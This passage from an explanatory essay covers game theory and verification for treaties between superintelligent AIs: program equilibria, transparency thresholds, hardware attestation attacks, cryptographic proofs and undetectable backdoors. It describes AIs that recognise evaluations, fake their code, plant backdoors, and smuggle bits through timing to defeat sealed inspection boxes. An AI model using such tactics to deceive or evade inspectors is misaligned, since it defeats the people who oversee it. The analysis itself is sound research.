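Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many imaginary rounds have come before, and simulates all the others in those earlier rounds. Because every simulation refers to an earlier round, the process has to end. With shared randomness, this method can sustain any achievable result that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness,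 no method based on simulation can sustain every result that programs like CliqueBot can. Three or more superintelligences that relied on simulation would therefore benefit from a source of random numbers that they all trusted.

### Machine-checked results

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand. Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. They chose a formal system based on Peano Arithmetic and measured proofs by their number of symbols. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. More than half of the work went into showing that the system can verify its own proofs using a bounded number of symbols, which earlier work on limited proofs had assumed.

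Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, given a large enough proof-search budget, this program defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had said it would cooperate. The program looks for a proof of a statement equivalent to "either I defect or you defect". Finding a proof makes it defect, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists whatever the opponent does. A program can therefore defect unconditionally even though its code looks conditional, and specialists who read this program's code missed that it does.

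Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. In the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, the swap also turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so one program's proof search succeeds exactly when the other's does. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. If DupocBot cooperated, CupodBot would defect and exploit it, but no opponent can exploit DupocBot. So for every proof budget, DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

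### When a program has to prove that a search failed

DupocBot cooperates with another DupocBot because its proof search succeeds, but other programs cooperate because their search fails, and it is much harder to prove that a search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove, in at most *k* symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols will find no such proof.

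A program can't always prove that a proof search fails within the same budget as the search itself. Consider a program that searches for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that it will itself defect. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. But if a proof of at most *k* symbols could show that the search fails and that the program therefore defects, the search would have found it. Any proof of the failure must therefore be longer than *k* symbols.

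No one knows how much longer such proofs must be in general. This depends on an open problem in logic: how many symbols the system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction. If about *n* symbols are not enough, DupocBot will defect against the program in the example, even though that program cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, and the outcomes of 9 of the 78 possible pairings depend on questions of this kind.

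PrudentBot is also affected. To check that an opponent such as DupocBot defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that a search fails. Barasz and colleagues solved this by letting PrudentBot use a stronger formal system for that step, and they expected their results to carry over to limited proofs. Duclaux and colleagues find that when PrudentBot has a single budget for both steps, even its cooperation with itself depends on the open problem. An AI system that cooperates by default and defects only on evidence of bad intent may seem friendlier than one that demands evidence first, but its cooperation can be harder to prove.

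### Which programs win

Duclaux and colleagues then let eight programs compete, each able to read the others' code in full.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
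| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies it |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it proves that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects |

If players can also choose among these programs at random, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate and get 2 in the first group, and both always defect and get 0 in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, a mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18 and get 1.5 on average.

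In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with a probability of at least one ninth, which helps deter the other from switching to DefectBot. If a player always chose CooperateBot, the other could switch to DefectBot and get 3. If the player instead chooses DupocBot one third of the time, DefectBot gets 3 in two thirds of the encounters and 0 in the rest. That averages 2, which is no better than cooperating. TitForTatBot can also help deter DefectBot, but OBot exploits TitForTatBot, so some DupocBot is still necessary.

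Programs may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists. To study this, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all 1,000, and in 955 it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

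Duclaux and colleagues then added a program that cooperates with everyone except an exact DupocBot, so it gives DefectBot a payoff of 3 and DupocBot nothing. With this program included, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and nearly all the others were still defecting when the simulation stopped. Adding a second program, which plays much like DupocBot but has different code, brought the figure back to 100%, because the first program defects only against DupocBot's exact code. They also reran the eight-program simulation with the opposite assumption about the open problem, that DupocBot can prove in time that the relevant searches fail. Under that assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation.

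These results show that cooperation can spread from many starting points, as well as survive where everyone already cooperates. But programs in the simulations earn rewards over a very large number of encounters, while a few superintelligences deciding whether to strike first might have only one. The researchers also chose the programs, each a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

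### Almost any bargain can be an equilibrium

Code-reading looks better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than it really is, because mutual cooperation is an obvious goal. The earlier theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers games without an obvious goal. It shows that conditional commitments can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Theorists call results of this type folk theorems.

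In the construction behind the theorem, each player's commitment names a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the plans match, the players carry out the plan. If they differ, each player makes its fallback move, chosen to keep the other's payoff as low as possible. A player therefore cannot gain by naming a different plan.

The random numbers let the plan include a fair lottery without an outside referee. The commitments add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If B picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number A picks, so A cannot rig the lottery. Such a lottery helps in the earlier game of fighting or giving way, where a shared coin toss gives each player 5 on average. If the players randomise separately with the same probability, they average at most 3.125 each, by fighting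 five eighths of the time.

The same mechanism supports unequal bargains just as firmly. Suppose that A and B's plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to toss a coin, with both cooperating on heads and only B cooperating on tails. A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. If B names any other plan to get better terms, A's commitment makes A defect, and B gets 0 at best. Both this plan and permanent mutual defection are equilibria.

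With more than two players, some sustainable bargains can be even harsher. Kalai and colleagues note that their result extends to larger groups if the other players can coordinate to punish anyone who deviates. Two AIs that could jointly ruin a third could hold it to terms that neither could impose alone.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect one bargain over another. In the earlier dispute over a prize, the bargaining range for A's share ran from 0.5 to 0.75. For every share in that range, there is an equilibrium in which both programs give A exactly that share and fight if the other program specifies anything else. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They think the parties will probably manage this if they can talk first. But a buyer and seller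 can walk away from a failed sale, whereas two superintelligences whose programs make incompatible demands will fight, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

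## How much one AI must know about another, and how it could check

The programs described so far can read each other's complete code. Two superintelligences would seldom know that much about each other. System A might know only which company built system B, or how B behaved in earlier dealings, and any code B handed over might be fake.

### Acting on partial information

Duclaux and colleagues adapted their eight competing programs to this situation. Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives a list of probabilities for which of the eight it is facing. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 called the caution parameter. Suppose DupocBot's list gives a probability of 0.5 to another DupocBot, 0.35 to TitForTatBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with all of these except DefectBot,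 so the total is 0.85. It cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

The transparency level measures how far a program's information about its opponent narrows down the opponent's identity. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. If the program still lacks *H* bits on average, the transparency level is 1 − *H*/3. The level is 0 if the program learns nothing about its opponent and 1 if it learns exactly which program it faces.

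Duclaux and colleagues tried two kinds of signal. Programs are hard to tell apart under behavioural signals if they make the same moves against most opponents, and under code-based signals if their code has a similar structure.

### Cheating that leaves no trace

Information about a rival supports cooperation only if the information would change when the rival's behavior changed. Suppose both sides currently cooperate, but A can always swap its program for one that looks the same to B and makes whatever move A likes. Duclaux and colleagues call such swaps undetectable deviations.

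1. A swaps its program for a lookalike that defects.
2. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates.
3. A's payoff rises from 2 to 3.
4. A gains by switching, so mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium.

The same argument rules out any outcome in which A could do better by changing its move while B's stayed the same. If B can also deviate unseen, and neither side picks its program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game without code-reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

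One opaque party is enough to cause this collapse. If only A can deviate unseen, A defects in every such equilibrium, and B then does best with a program that always defects. So a superintelligence that made itself completely transparent would get no cooperation from a rival that stayed hidden.

Imperfect detection can be enough, however. Suppose B notices A's swap with probability *d* before B moves, and defects if it notices. A then gets 3(1 − *d*) on average by cheating and 2 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by cheating if *d* is at least one third. B needs much more reliable detection when A could gain more by cheating. If an undetected cheat would let A destroy B, and A valued that at 100, B would have to catch it at least 98% of the time.

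### How much transparency cooperation takes

Duclaux and colleagues raised the transparency level in steps of 0.01 and looked for the point at which a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared.

| Caution α | Threshold, behavioural signals | Threshold, code-based signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
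| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. When α is 0.8 and the signals are behavioural, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency level of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycle endlessly and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

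Some of these thresholds are low. A level of 0.48 leaves about as much doubt as a choice among three equally likely programs. When α is 0.5, cooperation can begin with as much doubt as a choice among about six such programs if the signals are behavioural, or about seven if they are based on code. But programs that require certainty (α = 1) need full transparency. No real inspection provides that, so a superintelligence with α set to 1 would never keep a treaty.

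The transparency level measures how much doubt a signal removes, whatever the doubt is about. If DupocBot learns that its opponent is either CooperateBot or DefectBot, it has gained two of the three bits, but it still doesn't know whether the opponent will cooperate. This may be why neither kind of signal always has the lower threshold. Code-based signals do when α is 0.7 or less, and behavioural signals do at 0.8 and 0.9.

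The numbers are weak evidence about neural networks. They depend on an assumption about the open problem on proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption there is no single threshold, because at high caution cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above those ranges. The programs also start with a complete list of eight candidates. Nobody could write such a list for neural networks, because changing one of a network's billions of parameters produces a different program that may behave the same.

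The result about undetectable deviations is more general, because it holds for any finite set of programs, and more worrying for large networks. With two possible moves, A can always deviate undetected only if at least two programs could produce each signal that B might observe. If B's signal has five possible values, that requires at least ten programs, so eight are too few. But there are vastly more possible neural networks than reports an inspector could write about them, so this counting argument doesn't rule out undetectable deviations there.

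### Cooperating with whatever is similar

Programs can cooperate even if each learns only one number about the other, a measure of how different they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies such programs. In its main example, each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. The payoffs are the same as above, apart from a constant.

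If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the error is never more than 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold by *x*, where *x* is at most one half. The gap is now *x*, so A cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x* and B with probability 1 − *x*. A's average payoff is

3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*.

A does worse than before, because it can't become readier to defect without also becoming less like B. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

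With a suitable measure of difference, this method can sustain every result that full transparency can. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that under some natural conditions, the best equilibrium in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and treats both players equally, which would make it much easier to choose among bargains. But when they trained two randomly initialised neural networks to respond to each other, the networks generally learned to defect. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

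*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models similarity as a weight *b* that a player gives to the possibility that its opponent will make the same choice. With the payoffs used here, two players following the same strategy cooperate if *b* is above one third and defect if it is below.

Similarity is a less promising basis for treaties between rivals. Superintelligences from different developers might not be very similar, and a trusted source, such as a mediator or a shared code base, has to supply the similarity score. The score also has to reflect whatever determines whether the AIs would keep the treaty. Matching weights may not be enough, because two copies of one model could have different secret instructions.

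### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

B could send A a program that keeps the treaty and then run a different one, or it could run the honest program in the building A inspects and another elsewhere. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that an AI could secretly change something in its surroundings before it rebuilt itself to be transparent. A complete inspection of the rebuilt AI would then find nothing wrong.

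Even an honest B may want to keep its code private, since A could copy it or search it for weaknesses. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect agents in this position to rely on a mediator that inspects the code and reports on it. They warn that the mediator could lie for bribes at little risk, because no single agent would have evidence of the fraud.

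#### Hardware attestation

Commercial processors already offer a check called remote attestation. When a program loads into a protected part of the machine, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A remote user can then compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. The processor also encrypts the program's memory, so the machine's owner can't easily read or alter it.

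The slowdown from this protection is small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same workloads with and without it. Running well-configured language models was about 1–3% slower, and training on eight chips was 10–13% slower. Bad configurations reduced speed by 30–40%. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

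Physical access is the main weakness. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one manufacturer's system, says users must trust both the manufacturer and whoever houses the running machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a physical attack called WireTap. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, it used less than $1,000 of equipment and took under 45 minutes to extract a key that could sign false reports. The attackers used a forged report to join a blockchain project's test network and received its secret seed. WireTap worked only on an older type of memory, but SecurityWeek reported that a later attack, TEE.fail, broke newer Intel and AMD systems and the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips.

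In TEE.fail, an attacker places a device between the memory and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so the attacker can infer secrets from patterns in the traffic. Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that a repair requires new hardware and that waiting for it is not realistic as of 2026. Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding a machine certify the unique identity of the machine's chip. Users could then confirm that the machine is in a secure building, with about five milliseconds of extra checking.

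That would reassure a customer who trusts the data centre, but it would not help two hostile AIs, because B guards its own machines. *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a way of attesting properties of large generative models, also excludes physical attacks. A superintelligence that made its own chips could sign any report it liked. Even a truthful report identifies only the loaded code, so A would still have to work out what that code will do.

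#### Jointly inspected hardware

The two sides could instead inspect each other's machines in person. Under Cold War arms treaties, American inspectors worked outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

A similar proposal for data centres tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. All data enters and leaves the building through optical fibre, and a glass splitter sends a copy of the light to each side's own computer. A's computer records a fingerprint of every output. Later, A picks some outputs at random, and B has to use the stored inputs and the model to reproduce them in a sealed room. Only a verdict leaves the room, so A can check B's work without taking B's secrets away.

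If *n* random checks all pass, A can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of the outputs broke the rules. (If the true share were 3/*n*, all the checks would pass about e⁻³, or 5%, of the time.) Three hundred checks bring the limit down to 1%, however large the data centre is. Random checks therefore catch widespread cheating, but they can easily miss a single act. If one output in a million is an order to attack, 10,000 checks will miss it 99% of the time.

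As of 2026 this design is still a proposal. It suits running finished models better than training them, because machines constantly exchange data during training. Its sealed rooms would have to withstand a superintelligence's attempts to smuggle information out. The design also covers only buildings that A knows about. Today a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so the parties to a treaty could keep count of the chips, but that would be much harder if B had its own factories in places that A couldn't visit.

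#### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust B's hardware. B first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network does. The fingerprint commits B to those weights without revealing them. For each output, B then supplies a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it from a given input. Cryptographers call such a proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else.

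Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose B claims that *M* times *N* equals *P*, where each matrix has a thousand rows and a thousand columns. A can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *M*(*Nr*) with *Pr*. This takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. If *P* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 comparisons, each with a new random column, let a wrong answer through less than once in a million attempts. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks that also hide the numbers.

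Producing the proof is the slow part. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that proofs for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model. They noted that most real systems therefore let participants act first and punish cheating later, which works badly when cheating is rare but very profitable. One such case cost its victims $20 million. Researchers are still trying to make proofs practical for large models. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof into one part for each layer of the network, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs of how a language model was trained.

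These proofs can show that a particular model produced an output, but not that B acts on that output, however little computation they require. B could produce valid proofs about a peaceful model while a different model commands its weapons. To prevent this, the weapons would have to reject any order without a valid proof, and A would need to inspect them to confirm that they do.

### Whether the code reveals the behaviour

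Suppose that A has a genuine copy of B and knows that there are no others. The simplest check is to test it. Tests work on any system, require little more than computing time, and need no theory of how the system works. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can pass every test and still do anything on inputs outside the test set. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from real situations, and they link this to a current concern about AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated. A superintelligence would be hard to fool, especially about something as important as a chance to disarm its only rival.

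#### Rice's theorem

A could instead try to work out B's behaviour from the code. But the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever break the treaty. For any harmless program, we could write a new one that runs it and then breaks the treaty. The new program breaks the treaty if and only if the harmless one finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do.

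Rice's theorem does not rule out treaties, because A doesn't have to judge every possible program. A can refuse to deal with any program that lacks a proof of good behaviour, and B can design its program to make the proof easy. DupocBot, for example, defects against any program it can't prove will cooperate.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. A could in principle try every input, but even a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

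#### Backdoors

B can also design a network to defeat inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to tell any applicant how to change a few digits of the application so that the model approves it.

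One version of this backdoor works on any model and uses digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic message. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if so. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find any input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. Further training may not remove the backdoor. But an inspector who read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

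Another version stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the "random" numbers it starts from. To detect this, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple networks with one hidden layer.

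Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to a class of deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers. The dishonest trainer knows a secret pattern that barely changes the output when added to an input, so the network treats two different inputs as nearly the same. The weights of honest and backdoored networks follow almost identical probability distributions, so no inspector can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Honest networks of this type contain such patterns too, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing the pattern, and inspecting the network can't reveal whether its trainer has that knowledge.

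None of these results shows that a superintelligence could hide a plan for war inside a mind that otherwise works normally. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor only makes different inputs look alike, and their proof requires restrictions on the network's design. They note that an earlier method for language models relies on a cryptographic tool that is still far from practical. They also credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors is so weak that someone without the key can manipulate the network more effectively than the key holder. Still, the results show that having a full copy of a network's weights does not guarantee knowing what its maker can get it to do.

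A can protect itself if it takes part before training begins. The two sides could generate the starting numbers together, as in a fair lottery where each contributes a random number, and B could then prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this defence realistic when the trainer supplies only computing power, but much harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise. The defence also comes too late for an AI that already exists, unless that AI agrees to hand over to a jointly built successor.

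#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. If they succeed, A could know how B would act in situations where nobody has tested it. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help AIs reason about one another, but in 2026 they still list this as future work.

An AI could make itself easier to check by building itself from separate modules that others can examine one at a time. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that this would probably not be enough, because an agent could use trustworthy modules in underhanded ways. Designs that are easy to interpret may be less capable, which would add to the competitive pressure to stay opaque.

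### Whether intelligence helps the checker or the deceiver

Greater intelligence would help both sides, but being much more intelligent than something doesn't guarantee understanding it. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a human has about 86 billion, yet *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that years of human effort have mostly failed to explain the worm's nervous system. Two superintelligences of similar ability would find it far harder to understand each other. Extra ability doesn't help A detect a backdoor that leaves no statistical trace, and it helps only somewhat against cheating that happens where A can't look.

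A can check B much more easily if B wants A to succeed. B could then rebuild itself in a form that is easy to check, choose its random numbers jointly with A, and supply a proof with every claim. A superintelligence should do this work better than any human engineer. A dishonest B could refuse to cooperate, but its refusal would be evidence of dishonesty if honest AIs had little reason to refuse. If openness is dangerous or takes too many resources, honest AIs would refuse too, and A could not tell them from dishonest ones.

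When two AIs can't check each other, a third might do it for them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that several AIs could jointly build an arbitrator, with far more computing power than any of them, only to judge whether promises were sincere. The builders would watch each other to make sure none of them biased it. The arbitrator would have to keep growing as the AIs it judged grew, and it would be worth having only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than the resources it used.

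A less demanding option is a chain of trust. If A shares many modules with B, and B has a long history with C, then B can vouch for A to C and for C to A. But each link adds a chance of error. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. That might be enough for trade, but it is well below the 98% needed in the earlier example, where a successful cheat could destroy its victim.

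## Bargaining with secrets and with incompatible demands

Two AIs that can make binding promises and read each other's code may still fight. One may have a secret that is too risky to reveal, or the two may commit to incompatible demands before either sees what the other has done. Theorists have proposed remedies for both problems. The remedy for secrets has been proven to work under strong assumptions, but the proof for the remedy for incompatible demands still has gaps.

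### How the chance to prove something forces disclosure

Suppose that B's strength is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, that A offers B better terms the stronger it thinks B is, and that B can prove its strength without using up any resources.

1. If B never proved anything, A would treat a silent B as average, with a strength of 5.5. Any B with a strength of 6 or more therefore does better by proving it.
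2. A silent B must then have a strength of 5 or less, which averages 3, so a B with 4 or 5 also does better by proving it.
3. A silent B now averages 2, so a B with 3 speaks up. That brings the average down to 1.5, so a B with 2 speaks up as well.
4. Only a B with a strength of 1 has nothing to gain by proof, so A can treat silence as an admission of a strength of 1.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments of this kind in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) explain in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that, under a range of conditions, players act as if everyone had disclosed everything. Unravelling would prevent the earlier war in which A gambled on B's secret cost of fighting. If B's costs were low, B would prove it, so A would infer high costs from silence.

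Unravelling depends on A assuming that a silent B is as weak as it could be. A can't assume this if a strong B might be unable to prove its strength, or if the proof might take too many resources. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a country that could prove its strength without using any resources but stays silent because inspectors who measured its army would find the army's weak point.

For example, suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B is weak. A would win a war with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong B, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If both knew B's strength, they would settle in the middle of the bargaining range, which gives A 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. If B can't prove its strength, A demands 0.8. A weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A's average payoff is 0.75. A demand that a strong B would accept gives A at most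 0.5.

A strong B would get 0.5 from war and 0.6 from a settlement based on its true strength. But an inspection would also show A which of two places is B's weak point. If A makes a surprise attack on the weak point, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2. If A attacks the other place, A loses 0.15. A won't guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. After an inspection, A would attack and leave B with 0.4, which is less than B would get from war, so a strong B refuses the inspection and fights. A weak B refuses too, so A learns nothing from a refusal.

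A also loses, because it gets 0.3 from a war with a strong B when it could have had 0.4. A would gladly promise not to attack the weak point, but B couldn't rely on an ordinary promise once the inspectors had reported.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

If neither side can prove its secret, better negotiating methods help only up to a point. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a seller and a buyer who each know only what an item is worth to themselves. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither party can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure for trading can meet all of these conditions:

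- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither party can gain by misreporting its value.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

Suppose A owns a data centre that is worth *s* to A and *b* to B, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. B will be tempted to understate *b* if doing so lowers the price. Charging B exactly *s* whenever *b* is greater than *s* removes that temptation, and paying A exactly *b* removes A's temptation to overstate *s*. Both then report honestly, and every worthwhile sale goes through. But somebody else has to supply the difference, *b* − *s*, which is the entire gain from the sale.

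The theorem shows that no cleverer scheme avoids the shortfall, which averages one sixth in this example. Without a subsidy, the best procedure makes the sale only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least a quarter. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gain.

Superintelligent negotiators could not do better, because the theorem covers every procedure, including those that nobody has thought of. The parties can still avoid war if they know of a deal that both prefer to war whatever the secret is. In the earlier dispute over B's cost of war, both sides preferred a split of 0.6 to 0.4 to war, whether B's cost was high or low. The theorem also assumes that the parties can report their secrets but not prove them, and AIs may be able to prove theirs.

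### Revealing a secret only to a party that cannot exploit it

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a program that decides how to act and whether to reveal the player's secret. B's program can reveal the weak point only if A's program will accept the fair settlement and leave the weak point alone. A strong B then gets 0.6 and A gets 0.4, so each gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

If each program waited to see whether the other would reveal its secret, both might wait forever. To avoid this, each program in the main proof checks whether the other is exactly the agreed program, much as CliqueBot does. If it is, both reveal their secrets and carry out the agreement; otherwise, the program reveals nothing and punishes the other side.

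DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this arrangement can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. These outcomes include ones with no waste. The result extends the earlier theorem about conditional commitments to games with secrets. When there are more than two players, the players punishing a cheat share their secrets with one another but hide them from the cheat, because the punishment may work only if the cheat doesn't know them.

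The economist Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who could make binding commitments but could not prove their secrets. The outcomes in her theorem also had to give no player a reason to lie, the condition that leads to the impossibility result in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Conditional disclosure makes that condition unnecessary because a program acts on secrets it has verified.

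Exact matching is as brittle here as it was for CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability ε, their program reveals its secret without checking the other programs. Otherwise it simulates them to check whether they would reveal their secrets and keep the agreement. Shared random numbers make all the simulations stop together. The design also prevents programs from detecting how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that could detect a simulation could keep the agreement there and break it in the real interaction.

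This flexibility makes the program slightly exploitable. If ε is 0.01, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. That hardly matters in a trade deal, but it could matter a lot if the highest payoff came from destroying a rival.

The theorem also has strong assumptions. Each side must be sure that the program it reads controls the other's behaviour and that the revealed secret is genuine. Both must start with the same probabilities for what the secrets might be, and they need a source of randomness that both trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the result an idealised standard and say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency it requires. An efficient equilibrium exists, but so do many others, and the parties still have to settle on one.

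#### Copies in a sealed box

A has to read B's program before B reveals anything, but the program may contain the secret. B could keep its strategy and its private information in separate modules and show A only the strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code, work out what each side's commitments imply, and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's program withheld, the box deletes its contents.

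The box doesn't need to exercise judgement, so the parties don't have to agree on a wise arbitrator. They could perhaps replace the box with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs.

Either way, even a tiny leak is enough to defeat the protection. In the example with the weak point, one smuggled bit would tell A which of the two places to attack. A superintelligent copy might hide that bit in the timing of its answer or in an unimportant digit of the proposed settlement. The two sides could reduce this risk by fixing the time and format of every report beforehand. They would still need to know that the copies were genuine and that neither side had tampered with the box.

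### Two demands for 60%

Even without secrets, A and B can demand more in total than is available. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs some time to verify what the other did, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

This can happen even if both AIs choose sensibly. Suppose the whole resource is worth 1 and a war leaves each side with 0.2. An AI that waits gets 0.4 if the other has locked in 60%, and 0.5 if the other has waited too. If A thinks B will lock in its demand with probability *q*, A's average payoffs are

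locking in: 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.6 − 0.4*q*,

waiting: 0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.5 − 0.1*q*.

Locking in is better whenever *q* is below one third. If A and B each put the other's chance of locking in at 20%, both lock in and they go to war. Each choice is reasonable given the beliefs behind it, but those beliefs are wrong, so A and B are not in a Nash equilibrium. Theorems about which equilibria exist therefore don't guarantee that they avoid war. For this reason, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption that AIs will be in equilibrium.

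#### The commitment race

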